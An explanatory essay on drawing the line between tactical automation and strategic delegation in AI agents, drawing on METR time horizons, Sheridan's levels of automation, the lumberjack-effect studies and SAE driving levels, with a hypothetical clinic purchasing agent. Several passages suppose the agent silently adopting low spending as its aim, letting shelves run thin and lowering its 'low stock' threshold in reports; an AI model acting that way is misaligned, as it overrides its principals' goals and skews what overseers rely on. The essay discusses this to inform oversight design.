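# Tactical automation and strategic delegation in AI agents: where the line falls and what oversight should follow

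## What tactical, strategic and delegated mean

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, placing orders or instructing other agents. In tactical automation, people set a task and the agent carries it out, making small choices along the way. In strategic delegation, people trust the agent to decide what the task should be, when to take it up and what it is for. Much ordinary work lies between the two, and it is often unclear which side a particular decision falls on. The distinction matters for oversight because a company gets little use from its agent if it checks every small choice, but if it checks nothing, it may find out late that the agent has been working towards something nobody asked for.

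In a hypothetical example, a chain of twelve clinics uses a purchasing agent to keep its shelves stocked with gloves, dressings, syringes and other supplies on a budget of €40,000 a month. The agent can read stock levels, place orders and call on other agents for help. Its mandate is what the chain has asked and allowed it to do, including the limits on money, tools and time.

### How long a task an agent can finish

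AI agents can complete increasingly long tasks without help. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks this with a measure called the time horizon. On its original chart, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), describes the abilities that matter for AI research as improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

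METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how this unit is measured. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and times them. It then runs a model on each task several times and fits a curve that estimates the model's chance of success from how long the task takes a person. The "50% time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The horizon therefore measures how hard a task is for a skilled person, and the agent usually works several times faster when it succeeds. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and its November update added tasks that take people far longer.

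"Half the time" is an average over tasks with very different results. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Difficulty also rises unevenly with the time a task takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten.

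These figures don't settle whether an agent can do a week's purchasing for twelve clinics, since METR's tasks come mostly from software work and horizons differ widely between fields. More importantly, METR writes its tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. Someone has therefore decided what counts as done before the model starts, so a long horizon is evidence only about carrying out a task that someone else has defined.

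Some evidence suggests that models are weaker at defining tasks than at completing them. In one of the tasks requiring judgment in METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI ability for METR's researchers to score. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two tasks are weak evidence for a general claim, but for now it would be a mistake to assume that a model able to finish a long task can also decide which task is worth doing.

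### Three levels of decision

The words "strategic" and "tactical" came into the study of automation partly from research on driving. In 1985 the Dutch psychologist John Michon divided what a driver does into three levels. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, adopts his division and gives examples. Strategic effort is trip planning, which means deciding whether, when and where to go, and by what route. Tactical effort is handling the vehicle in traffic, such as deciding to overtake a lorry or choosing a speed. Operational effort is making split-second corrections to steering, braking and acceleration to keep the car in its lane.

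The levels differ in timescale. *Learning Personalized Discretionary Lane-Change Initiation for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2020) assigns minutes or hours to strategic decisions, seconds to tactical ones and hundreds of milliseconds to operational ones. A choice at one level also shapes the choices below it. A driver who has decided to reach the airport by noon will overtake more often than one out for a Sunday drive.

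All three have rough counterparts in software. Operational decisions are moment-to-moment control, such as filling in an order form or reloading a supplier's website that failed to load, in the case of the purchasing agent. Tactical decisions are the choices an agent makes while carrying out a task, such as how much to order. Strategic decisions are about whether to act, when, and for what purpose.

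The words "whether" and "when" can mislead here, since they apply to both strategic and tactical decisions. A driver decides whether and when to travel, which is strategic, and then whether and when to overtake, which is tactical. The difference is that deciding to travel creates the task, while deciding to overtake happens within it. For the purchasing agent, the mandate sets that boundary. Ordering gloves on Tuesday rather than Thursday is tactical, because the chain has already asked for gloves. Starting to buy furniture for the waiting rooms would be strategic, even if the chairs were cheap and the clinics needed them.

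Other fields use these words differently. In military usage, strategy concerns the aims of a war and the means a state commits to them, operations are the campaigns that serve the strategy, and tactics are the handling of forces in battle. "Operational" is therefore the middle level, whereas in Michon's scheme for drivers it is the lowest. Traffic engineers keep Michon's order but apply the levels to different decisions. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) defines the levels as short, medium and long term, and classes controlling an intersection as operational, diverting traffic onto other routes as tactical, and planning a new road as strategic. Route choice is tactical for the engineer who manages a city's roads, although it is strategic for a driver planning a trip. SAE International, whose levels exclude strategic decisions from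 the task they grade, warns that the three terms "may have different meanings in other contexts".

### Three things people mean by "strategic"

People call a decision strategic for three different reasons: it reaches far into the future, it affects a lot at once, or it sets the purpose of the work. Papers on driving differ in which of these they emphasize. The 2020 lane-change paper describes the strategic level as concerned with "long-term or large-scale decisions", which covers time and extent. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) emphasizes purpose, describing the user as controlling strategic tasks either directly or "by defining the objectives of a possible automation". The difference rarely matters for a car trip, because choosing a destination settles the next few hours, the whole journey and its purpose at once.

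With a software agent, one of these properties can easily occur without the others. Suppose the purchasing agent signs a five-year contract, at the going price, for the paper that one clinic's label printer uses. Most of the staff may leave before the contract ends, but hardly anything depends on it, and nobody's aims have changed.

Now suppose the usual couriers go on strike, and the agent moves all twelve clinics to another firm for one morning's delivery. If the new firm doesn't turn up, every clinic runs short at the same time. The decision affects many clinics, but the arrangement ends by noon and its purpose was clear from the start.

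Finally, suppose a clinic needs one box of dressings. The agent can buy a cheap kind or a slightly more expensive kind that hurts less to remove. Its mandate covers cost and stock but not pain. Whichever kind it buys, the agent decides whether patients' comfort counts, which is a choice of ends even though only a few euros and a few days are at stake.

The choice of ends is the most useful of the three for drawing the line between tactical and strategic, because it is the hardest to limit in advance. A manager can cap the other two with numbers, such as a maximum of one year per contract, €2,000 per order, or three clinics affected by a change at a time. Ordinary software can enforce these caps without anyone judging the agent's reasons. No comparable number exists for ends, so an agent can stay within every cap and still pursue the wrong ones.

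A tactical decision can still be unsafe. The courier switch is tactical on this definition, but it could leave twelve clinics without syringes. Whatever a decision's level, how closely someone should watch it depends partly on how long it binds and how much it affects.

### Automation, delegation and oversight

Automation means that a machine does work that a person would otherwise do. Delegation means giving another party a task along with some authority to decide how, or whether, to do it. Either can happen without the other. A stock program that orders 500 gloves whenever a clinic's count drops below 200 automates the ordering, but it has no authority to decide anything, because the manager who picked those two numbers made the decision for every later order. A manager who tells a new employee to "keep us in gloves" delegates the same job without automating it. Giving an AI agent that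 instruction both automates and delegates the job.

Delegation can also transfer different amounts of authority, and philosophers and computer scientists have developed theories of what it transfers. The chain might let its agent choose only quantities, choose among approved suppliers, or decide that a clinic can do without an item. Because people often delegate tactical decisions too, "tactical automation" and "strategic delegation" are two ends of a range, with many cases in between. Sub-delegation occurs when an agent passes part of its task and authority to another agent or to a person.

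People can oversee an agent's action before, during or after it. Approval comes before the action, so the agent can't place an order until the purchasing manager signs it off. This can stop a mistake before any money is spent, but the agent has to wait. In monitoring, someone watches while the agent works and can step in, but agents usually work several times faster than people, so it is hard to keep up. Review comes afterwards, as when the manager reads through the month's orders. By then the clinics have paid for any mistake, though the manager can still return goods, correct the mandate or take away the agent's authority.

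In escalation, the agent stops and refers a decision to a person because it recognises that the decision is not its own to make. A standing approval rule does not depend on that recognition. For example, a rule that every order above €2,000 needs a signature applies whether or not the agent notices anything unusual about the order.

### Five decisions for one agent

In the course of an ordinary month the purchasing agent might face these decisions:

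1. How many boxes of gloves to order for a clinic whose stock is running low.
2. Which supplier to use this week, when two offer the same syringes at different prices and delivery times.
3. Which helper agent to use for comparing prices, when one belongs to the clinic chain and a faster one belongs to an outside company.
4. What to buy in place of a disinfectant that has vanished from the market because its maker stopped producing it.
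5. Whether low spending may outrank full shelves, so that the agent lets stocks run thin in order to finish the month under budget.

Choosing the order size and the week's supplier is tactical on almost any reading, because the chain has said what it wants and the agent is working out how to get it. Deciding how to trade spending against stock is strategic, even if the decision affects only one shelf for one week. The chain set the budget as a limit, and an agent that starts treating low spending as an aim has changed what it is working for. Each order may still look reasonable, so a manager who approves orders one at a time could easily miss the change.

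The helper and the disinfectant are harder to place. Choosing a helper is like choosing a tool, but the helper may make its own choices, and the outside company's agent would see what the clinics buy and what they pay. Replacing the disinfectant is like changing supplier, but the agent might have to choose between a product that is gentler on the skin and one that kills more kinds of germ. The old product did both well enough, so nobody at the chain ever had to say which mattered more.

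## Sheridan's ten levels and the four functions

Many later scales of automation, including some for cars, aircraft and AI agents, draw on a list of ten levels that two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote for underwater robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how a person could control an undersea vehicle, with its sensors and mechanical arms, from a distance. Divers were reaching the limit of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot to do such jobs alone, so the person and the computer would have to share the work. The ten levels describe ways of sharing a single decision.

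People usually quote the shorter version from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The table paraphrases it and applies each level to one of the purchasing agent's decisions, this week's choice of syringe supplier.

| Level | What the computer does | The purchasing agent choosing a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The manager compares suppliers and places the order |
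| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The agent lists every supplier that has syringes |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The agent lists the best three |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The agent recommends one supplier |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The agent orders once the manager has signed |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The agent orders at noon unless the manager objects |
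| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The agent orders and sends the manager a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The agent orders, and the manager has to ask to find out |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The agent orders, and judges whether the manager needs to know |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | The agent orders and takes no account of the manager |

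At levels 1 to 4 the person takes the action, and the levels differ in how much of the choosing the computer does. From level 5 the computer acts, and what varies is the person's chance to stop it or find out. Level 5 requires the person's approval, and level 6 allows only a veto. At levels 7 to 9 the person can only review the action afterwards, with less assurance at each level of being told about it. The upper half of the scale therefore measures oversight more than the machine itself. For example, a manager can move the same purchasing agent from level 5 to level 7 by changing one setting.

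The 1978 original was more detailed than the short form. For each level, Sheridan and Verplank listed what the human does in one column and what the computer does in another, with arrows showing how the decision passes between them. The entries use simple verbs for steps such as getting the options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the other party. At level 5, the computer gets the options and selects one, the human approves it, and the computer starts the action. The short form keeps the outcome of this exchange but leaves out who does each step.

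The top level also changed. In the original 1978 list, a computer at level 10 does the whole job if it decides that the job should be done. In the 2000 version, it decides everything, with no separate mention of whether to do the job. That decision is strategic in Michon's scheme for drivers, and the 1978 list included it only at level 10. Neither version has a separate level for an agent that finds its own tasks but asks before acting. If the purchasing agent proposes new chairs for the waiting rooms without being asked to consider them, then waits for a signature, it is still at level 5.

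### Four functions, each with its own level

Parasuraman and colleagues proposed a model that divides what a machine can do for a person into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action, and carrying it out. The ten levels cover only selecting an action. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, reprints the 2000 list in a paper on aviation automation, under a heading that limits it to "Decision and Action Selection".

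For the purchasing agent, acquiring information means reading stock counts and price lists. Analysing it means working out that a clinic will run out of gloves on Friday. Selecting an action means deciding to order 400 gloves from a particular supplier, and carrying it out means sending the order.

Each function can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, so the model describes a system by four settings instead of one. The clinic chain could let software count the stock and forecast shortages, have the manager choose every purchase, and let the software send the orders. Or it could have nurses count the boxes by hand while the agent chooses what to buy. People might call both arrangements "half automated", but they go wrong in different ways. In the first, the manager can notice an absurd forecast before spending money on it. In the second, a nurse's miscount can go straight into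 an order.

Parasuraman and colleagues propose that a designer choose the settings by looking first at how each one affects the people who work with the system, and then at other criteria, including the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. The stakes therefore help determine which level a designer should choose, but they can't be inferred from the level, since a system running at level 7 could be choosing gloves or closing a clinic.

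### Rating a decision and rating a job

Suppose the agent sends the manager a summary every Friday of what it has done. It orders gloves and picks the week's syringe supplier without asking, then lists the quantities and the supplier in the summary, so both decisions are at level 7. It logs which helper agent compared the prices but shows the manager the log only on request, which is level 8. For the discontinued disinfectant, it offers three substitutes and lets the manager choose, which is level 3. Partway through the month, it decides that low spending matters more than full shelves and starts letting stocks run low. It reports this on Friday as well, so this decision is also at level 7.

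The new aim gets the same score as the glove order and the choice of supplier. These ratings are correct, because the scale measures how the agent and the manager divide a decision, whatever the decision is about. A manager needs another way to identify which decisions are strategic.

The scale also has no rule for combining the ratings of individual steps in a long job. If restocking all twelve clinics takes 200 steps, the scale gives 200 ratings. Averaging them would treat the levels as evenly spaced, although nobody has shown that moving from level 5 to level 6 matters as much as moving from 1 to 2. Using the highest rating would put the whole job at level 10 if the agent had reloaded one frozen web page without telling anyone. Using the lowest would put it at level 5 if the manager had signed one order and the agent had done everything else alone. Weighting the steps by importance would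 make more sense, but the result would then depend mostly on the weights, which the scale doesn't supply.

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) revisits a 1998 experiment in a nuclear plant simulator, for which two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six realistic scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check the classification against records of how many automatic devices had been active, for how long, and when operators had replaced them by hand. They tried subtracting the manual work from the automatic work, comparing durations, combining duration with frequency, and leaving out the manual work altogether. None of these formulas reproduced the experts' classification, and their results varied so widely that a scenario could be given "almost any" level depending on the formula.

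### What happens to people as machines do more

Most experiments on levels of automation have tested how they affect the person who shares the work. The usual worry is that someone with little to do will lose what researchers call "situation awareness", a grasp of what is happening in the system, and be unprepared when the machine fails.

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had thirty people do a simulated control task at various levels of automation. The levels differed in whether the person, the computer or both watched the displays, generated options, selected one and implemented it. The automation failed several times, and the researchers measured how well people recovered.

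People gained most when the computer implemented the decisions, but only while it was working. After a failure, people who had not been implementing decisions themselves recovered less well. Performance was worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. When the computer selected the option, people had a lighter workload and better situation awareness, though performance improved only slightly.

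Because single experiments often disagree, a 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 of them. Three of the researchers and a colleague later summarised the findings in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020). A higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance while everything works, but makes things worse when the automation fails. This pattern is called the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

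The 18 experiments measured different things, so the group ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then calculated how well the two rankings matched. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is +1 when the rankings agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. They counted a condition as more automated if it had a higher level of automation or automated a later function, such as selecting actions instead of analysing information. They had no way to compare a high level of automation in an early function with a low level in a later one, but none of the experiments required it.

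Across the experiments, tau averaged +0.51 for performance while the automation worked, −0.34 for performance after it broke down, −0.24 for workload, and −0.29 for situation awareness. People with more automation thus tended to do better and work less hard when nothing failed, but they understood less of what was going on and coped worse when they had to take over.

The trade-off was sharpest where automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. The researchers' explanation is that people who choose actions themselves stay familiar with the system, so they are better prepared to run it by hand.

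This boundary is a rival place for oversight to change. It would separate an agent that warns the manager of a glove shortage from one that decides to buy 400 gloves, whatever the purchase is for. The boundary is easy to find in practice because it depends on whether the agent may choose orders, so nobody has to judge the agent's reasons. It also reflects a real danger that, if the agent breaks down after six months, a manager who has chosen no orders in that time may not know which clinic needs what.

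But this boundary doesn't separate tactical from strategic decisions. All five of the purchasing agent's decisions involve selecting an action, so if the agent makes them, all five are on the far side of the boundary. An agent can also change the aim of the work without crossing it. Suppose the agent only analyses stock, and the manager chooses every order. To save money, the agent starts reporting a shelf as "low" at 50 gloves instead of 200. The manager still chooses every order, but relies on reports in which the agent has already put saving money ahead of keeping the shelves full.

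The evidence for the boundary is also weaker than a figure of −0.90 suggests. The researchers chose this comparison after their main analysis, and only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Endsley and Kaber found the opposite effect on awareness, since their participants understood the situation better when the computer selected the option.

### Does the trade-off appear in real work?

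Most of the people in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the experiments included participants who weren't students, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Routine performance rose with automation in just one of the four, an experiment with airline pilots. It fell in another and showed no relationship in the other two. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none found that automation affected it.

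Jamieson and Skraaning had also looked for the effect in nuclear plant simulators. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% reactor power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers searched the recordings, logs and interviews for moments when operators had lost track of what the plant was doing, and identified 17 probable cases. The conclusion after experts examined these cases was that the expected harm to performance was absent. In a 2002 experiment, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no measurable effect on workload, situation awareness or performance after failures. However, most of the participants were engineers working alone, whereas licensed crews normally run plants.

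*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a further experiment that did use licensed crews. The crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant, with computer support ranging from none to a high degree of automation. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The expected effects on workload and on performance after failures did not appear.

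Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. In the "failures", a valve in the plant didn't close, but the computer system helping the crew kept working. A system that helps people manage faults may well help more when it is more automated, as long as it doesn't fail itself. For the purchasing agent, the valve fault is comparable to a supplier missing a delivery, not to the agent ordering the wrong syringes.

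They also questioned the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show both sides of a trade-off, and with eight crews in each condition it could have missed a real effect. The operators' own ratings of how far they had lost touch with the work did fit the lumberjack effect.

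In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion. I think the point about the valve conclusively rules out reading their experiment as a refutation, but it doesn't show that skilled workers suffer the effect.

Together, the two sides leave the question open for experienced people doing complicated work. It is even more open for a purchasing manager, who knows the job better than a student in a laboratory but, unlike a reactor crew, probably never practises taking over.

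### Why critics want to drop the levels

Some industries have tried levels and given them up. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation working group, which found that several airlines had written rigid levels into their policies, then dropped them because pilots combine autopilot features in ways that don't form a single hierarchy. Engineers who automate oil drilling had a similar experience. When a software architect from the oilfield company Schlumberger asked at a 2014 workshop whether anyone found the levels useful, nobody said yes.

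*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, a 2012 report by a task force of the Defense Science Board, gave the US military the same advice. It recommended that the Department of Defense, which the board advises, abandon "levels of autonomy". It argued that levels focus attention on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator work together. They also suggest that a machine stays at one level for a whole mission, when it may be at several at once. The purchasing agent, for example, might reorder gloves unasked while it waits for a signature on a contract.

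The task force proposed looking at each design in three ways. One is to examine how the division of work changes between phases of a mission. Another is to set out the trade-offs, such as a plan that gives precise results in expected conditions but fails in unexpected ones. A third, which the task force calls "cognitive echelon", is to consider whose work the computer takes on. A vehicle operator controls movement and sensors, a team leader plans the mission, and a commander assesses the situation and handles contingencies.

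Echelons match the distinction between tactical and strategic more closely than levels do. In the clinic chain, a storeroom clerk could decide how many gloves to order, but only a director could decide that saving money matters more than full shelves. Both choices scored 7, but we can tell them apart by asking whose decision each one is. The answer depends on the organisation, though, and helps little in a small clinic where one person does all three jobs.

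In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) object to dividing the work by level. Their alternative, coactive design, starts from how people and machines depend on each other during a job. For each part of the work, the designer asks who can do it, who could help, and what each would need from the other. Each party should be able to see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and influence it.

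In the case of the discontinued disinfectant, the agent knows the prices and delivery times, while an infection-control nurse knows which germs matter in each clinic. Setting a level of automation determines only who makes the choice. A designer using coactive design would also consider whether the nurse can see which products the agent has ruled out, and can tell it to reconsider one without taking over the whole purchase. But someone has to do this analysis for every kind of task, and it produces no simple rating for comparing agents. It also works best when a person is available, and an agent may place orders overnight.

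The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has a different objection. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he calls the ten levels "mind-limiting" because they imply that more automation must mean less human control. He puts the two on separate axes, so that a system can have plenty of both, as with a surgical robot that lets a surgeon make more precise cuts. An airbag has high automation and little human control, since nobody has time to intervene, while playing the piano involves little automation and a lot of human control.

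Shneiderman also rejects treating computers as teammates or "co-active partners", because he wants responsibility to stay clearly with people. In practice his designs and coactive ones would be similar in many ways, since both let people see what a machine is doing and change it.

Separate axes suit the purchasing agent well. The manager could set a minimum stock for every clinic, review and change the month's plan, then let the agent place 300 orders alone. The agent would do nearly all the work while the manager kept control of the goals. On the ten-level list, those 300 orders would score 7 or higher regardless of the manager's control. But Shneiderman's diagram gives no way to measure control, and a manager who can steer an agent may not do so.

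Sheridan accepts part of the criticism. According to Canellas and Haga (2020), he has explained that he never intended the levels as "a prescription for designing automation". In a remark from 2000 that Shneiderman quotes, he was already surprised that people had taken them so seriously. EE World quotes him from a later journal issue on the subject, where he doubts that deciding how to divide work between people and machines can ever become a science. He expects the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

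Others still see a use for levels in design. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that simplifying the trade-off model in some places and elaborating it in others can answer some of the criticisms. For an AI agent, the list is most useful for choosing a form of oversight after someone has decided how much a decision matters. A manager could put changes to the agent's goal at level 5 and orders for gloves at level 7, but would need a reason from outside the scale for treating them differently.

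## Driving automation levels and the decisions they exclude

Sheridan's list rates how a person and a computer share a decision, whatever the decision is about. The best-known scale for cars, SAE International's J3016, instead defines the task of driving and grades a system by how much of that task it performs. That definition excludes all strategic decisions, so no level on the scale covers them.

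### The task behind the levels

J3016 grades the "dynamic driving task", which is everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. SAE International lists six subtasks:

1. steering
2. speeding up and slowing down
3. watching for objects and events, and preparing to respond
4. carrying out the response
5. planning manoeuvres
6. making the vehicle noticeable with lights, the horn, signals or gestures

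Steering and speed control are operational. Planning manoeuvres and making the vehicle noticeable are tactical, while watching and responding are partly both.

A system has a level above 0 only if it does some of this continuously as traffic changes. Automatic emergency braking doesn't qualify, because it steps in only for a moment. Neither does conventional cruise control, which holds a speed without responding to traffic. Levels apply to features rather than whole cars, so the same car can have a Level 2 motorway assistant and a Level 4 valet-parking feature, and the level at any moment depends on which one is on.

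| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
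| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The operational design domain is the set of conditions that the manufacturer designed a feature for, such as places, speeds, weather, times of day and road markings. One example in the standard is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

Fallback is the response when the automation can't continue because something has failed or the car is leaving its design domain. A person may take over the driving. Otherwise, the person or the system brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Parking on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on is a typical example.

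### What changes between Levels 2 and 5

Between Levels 2 and 3, the job of watching the road passes from the driver to the system. A Level 2 feature steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to spot whatever it misses and may have to act without warning. A Level 3 system does the whole driving task while it is on, so the person can stop watching. They only have to be "receptive", the way someone can notice a fire alarm without listening for it.

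A Level 3 system also has to detect when it is about to leave its design domain or has developed a fault. It then issues a "request to intervene" and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person takes over. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for J3016, explained in SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) that this handover can't happen in the middle of an emergency, so the system has to deal with anything urgent first.

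Responsibility for the fallback moves from the person to the system between Levels 3 and 4. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, so its passenger can sleep. Some Level 3 systems can pull over by themselves in some places, but they are still Level 3 because they need a person's help in others. Wendling gave the example of a failure on a bridge with no hard shoulder.

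The same distinction applies to remote help. Suppose a driverless car is stuck behind a double-parked van. Wendling said the car is Level 3 if someone in a control room steers it round the van with a joystick, and Level 4 if that person sends instructions and the car does the driving.

The levels also differ in how soon a person in the vehicle can take control. A Level 3 system gives up control as soon as the person asks, but a Level 4 system may wait until it has finished a tight bend or left a convoy whose gaps are too small for a human driver.

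Levels 4 and 5 differ only in their design domain. A Level 5 system can drive anywhere in its region that a typically skilled driver could, in any conditions such a driver could manage. It may still pull over and wait if the road floods.

### Why a Level 5 car need not choose a destination

SAE International excludes decisions about whether, when and where to go, and by what route, from the dynamic driving task at every level of automation. It considers these the user's decisions, even when navigation software works out the route. In the standard's example of a Level 5 vehicle, the user "simply inputs a destination" and the car drives there. A car can therefore be Level 5 even if it never sets off until someone gives it a destination.

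The standard does allow for automating some strategic choices. In a ride-hailing or delivery fleet, software may choose departure times, routes and even destinations "in accordance with purposes defined by the user", here the dispatcher. A driverless taxi might go to a stadium shortly before a concert ends, without anyone sending it there. Its software chose the destination, but the company gave it the purpose of finding paying passengers. This taxi has the same J3016 level as an identical one that waits for an address.

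The standard thus separates choosing a destination from setting a purpose, and it assumes that people will still set the purpose. SAE International makes the same assumption when it explains why it avoids the word "autonomous". It argues that even the most advanced driving systems are not "self-governing", because they run on algorithms and obey users' commands. The assumption is reasonable for a car, which has little room to reinterpret an address. It is less safe for an agent told to "keep us in gloves", because the agent must interpret that instruction before following it.

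However, the exclusion doesn't exactly match the distinction between means and ends, because J3016 excludes both the destination and the route, which is a means of reaching it. The standard also uses "goal" in a narrow sense. A remote assistant may give a car revised goals, for example by sending a new path around roadworks, but choosing a new destination is not part of remote assistance. Anyone borrowing these terms for software has to specify which sense they mean.

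A more general scale has the same gap. In *Towards a Taxonomy of Autonomous Systems*, Kugele, Petrovska and Gerostathopoulos grade systems by how often they need user input. For systems that need it from time to time, they define α as the share of time steps with no user input, so a system with α close to 1 is nearly autonomous. If the purchasing manager writes to the agent in 12 of the 720 hours in a month, α is 708/720, or about 0.98. The taxonomy's top level requires no input except "initial strategic or goal-setting information", an exception that appears in the description of the level but not in the formula.

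The measure also gives a message about which gloves to buy the same weight as one about whether saving money may take priority over keeping shelves full. If the agent decided the second question alone instead of asking, α would go up. Kugele and colleagues recognise that messages differ in how much they convey, and leave the problem to future research.

### What a level leaves open

J3016 includes three cautions that are easy to lose when someone copies its levels into another field.

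The manufacturer assigns a driving automation level based on what it designed the feature to do, whereas METR's time horizon measures what a model did. SAE International states that no set of tests could conclusively verify a level. A Level 5 feature remains Level 5 even if it meets a road it can't handle, and a person who falls asleep while a Level 3 system is driving still officially has the role of being ready to take over. A level therefore describes the role the designer expects people to play, and gives no evidence that they or the system will perform as expected.

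A Level 4 system is also not necessarily better or more sophisticated than a Level 3 system. Airport shuttles have operated at Level 4 for decades because they follow a fixed course behind barriers. A Level 3 system that drives on open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. The system does take on more of the driving as the level rises, but a description of a feature is incomplete without both its level and its design domain. SAE International also rejects labels such as "Level 2.5" because there are no intermediate levels.

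Finally, a level imposes no requirements. If a system described as Level 4 sometimes relies on a remote person for its fallback, it is correctly called Level 3, but the standard gives no grounds for calling it unsafe or non-compliant. Requirements come from elsewhere, such as the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems, which received formal approval in June 2026, according to China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026).

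### A design domain for the purchasing agent

A car's manufacturer defines its design domain. The company that trained the purchasing agent's language model probably never considered glove purchases for clinics, so the clinic chain, or whoever sells it the agent, would have to define the agent's domain.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed defining design domains for AI systems in general. Khlaaf argues that general-purpose models have so many possible uses that nobody can assess their risks without one. Aviation authorities likewise approve a particular design against particular requirements rather than certifying a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each use, including the field, the people involved and the assets at stake. The purchasing agent belongs to two of the fields on Khlaaf's list, commerce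 and human health, because buying the wrong disinfectant wastes money and may leave dangerous germs alive.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose agents from domain-specific ones, which have a fixed scope of tasks and only the tools those tasks need. The purchasing agent could be domain-specific, with access to stock counts and suppliers but not to patient records. This restriction helps, but the right tools can still fail in the wrong conditions, so the chain might also require that a clinic has counted its stock within the past day, that the supplier is on an approved list, and that the price is within 20% of last month's. Ordinary software could check all three before each order.

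A short lapse in the required conditions need not count as leaving the domain. J3016 describes a Level 3 feature that needs visible lane markings but can handle a short faded stretch by other means, such as a digital map. It requests help when the markings disappear for longer. Similarly, the agent could tolerate a supplier's website being down for ten minutes and ask for help if it was down all day.

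*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to agents built on language models. Its design domain includes rules about authorisation and privacy as well as physical conditions. Within that domain, an "autonomy envelope" sets the agent's level of autonomy, the actions and tools it is permitted, and the longest it may run before a checkpoint. The envelope tightens as conditions get worse. On a normal day the purchasing agent might place orders for eight hours between checkpoints, but if the stock counts were out of date it might only be allowed to read prices. The proposal is a sketch, and its worked example is a robot that visits people in their rooms. If one room is off limits, the robot skips it and makes the other visits. The purchasing agent could similarly drop one supplier and continue with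 the rest.

Putting authorisation into the design domain allows a single check before each action, but it combines two problems with different remedies. The manager can approve an order that is over the spending limit, but approval doesn't make week-old stock counts accurate. It is therefore useful to keep the agent's mandate separate from the conditions in which it works properly.

Neither kind of limit detects a change of purpose, and spending caps don't either. Similarly, a car can stay within its design domain while driving to the wrong address.

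### Who could take over

A Level 3 design needs someone who is qualified and able to take over, and receptive to a request to do so. The purchasing manager is qualified, but may be asleep when the agent places an order at two in the morning.

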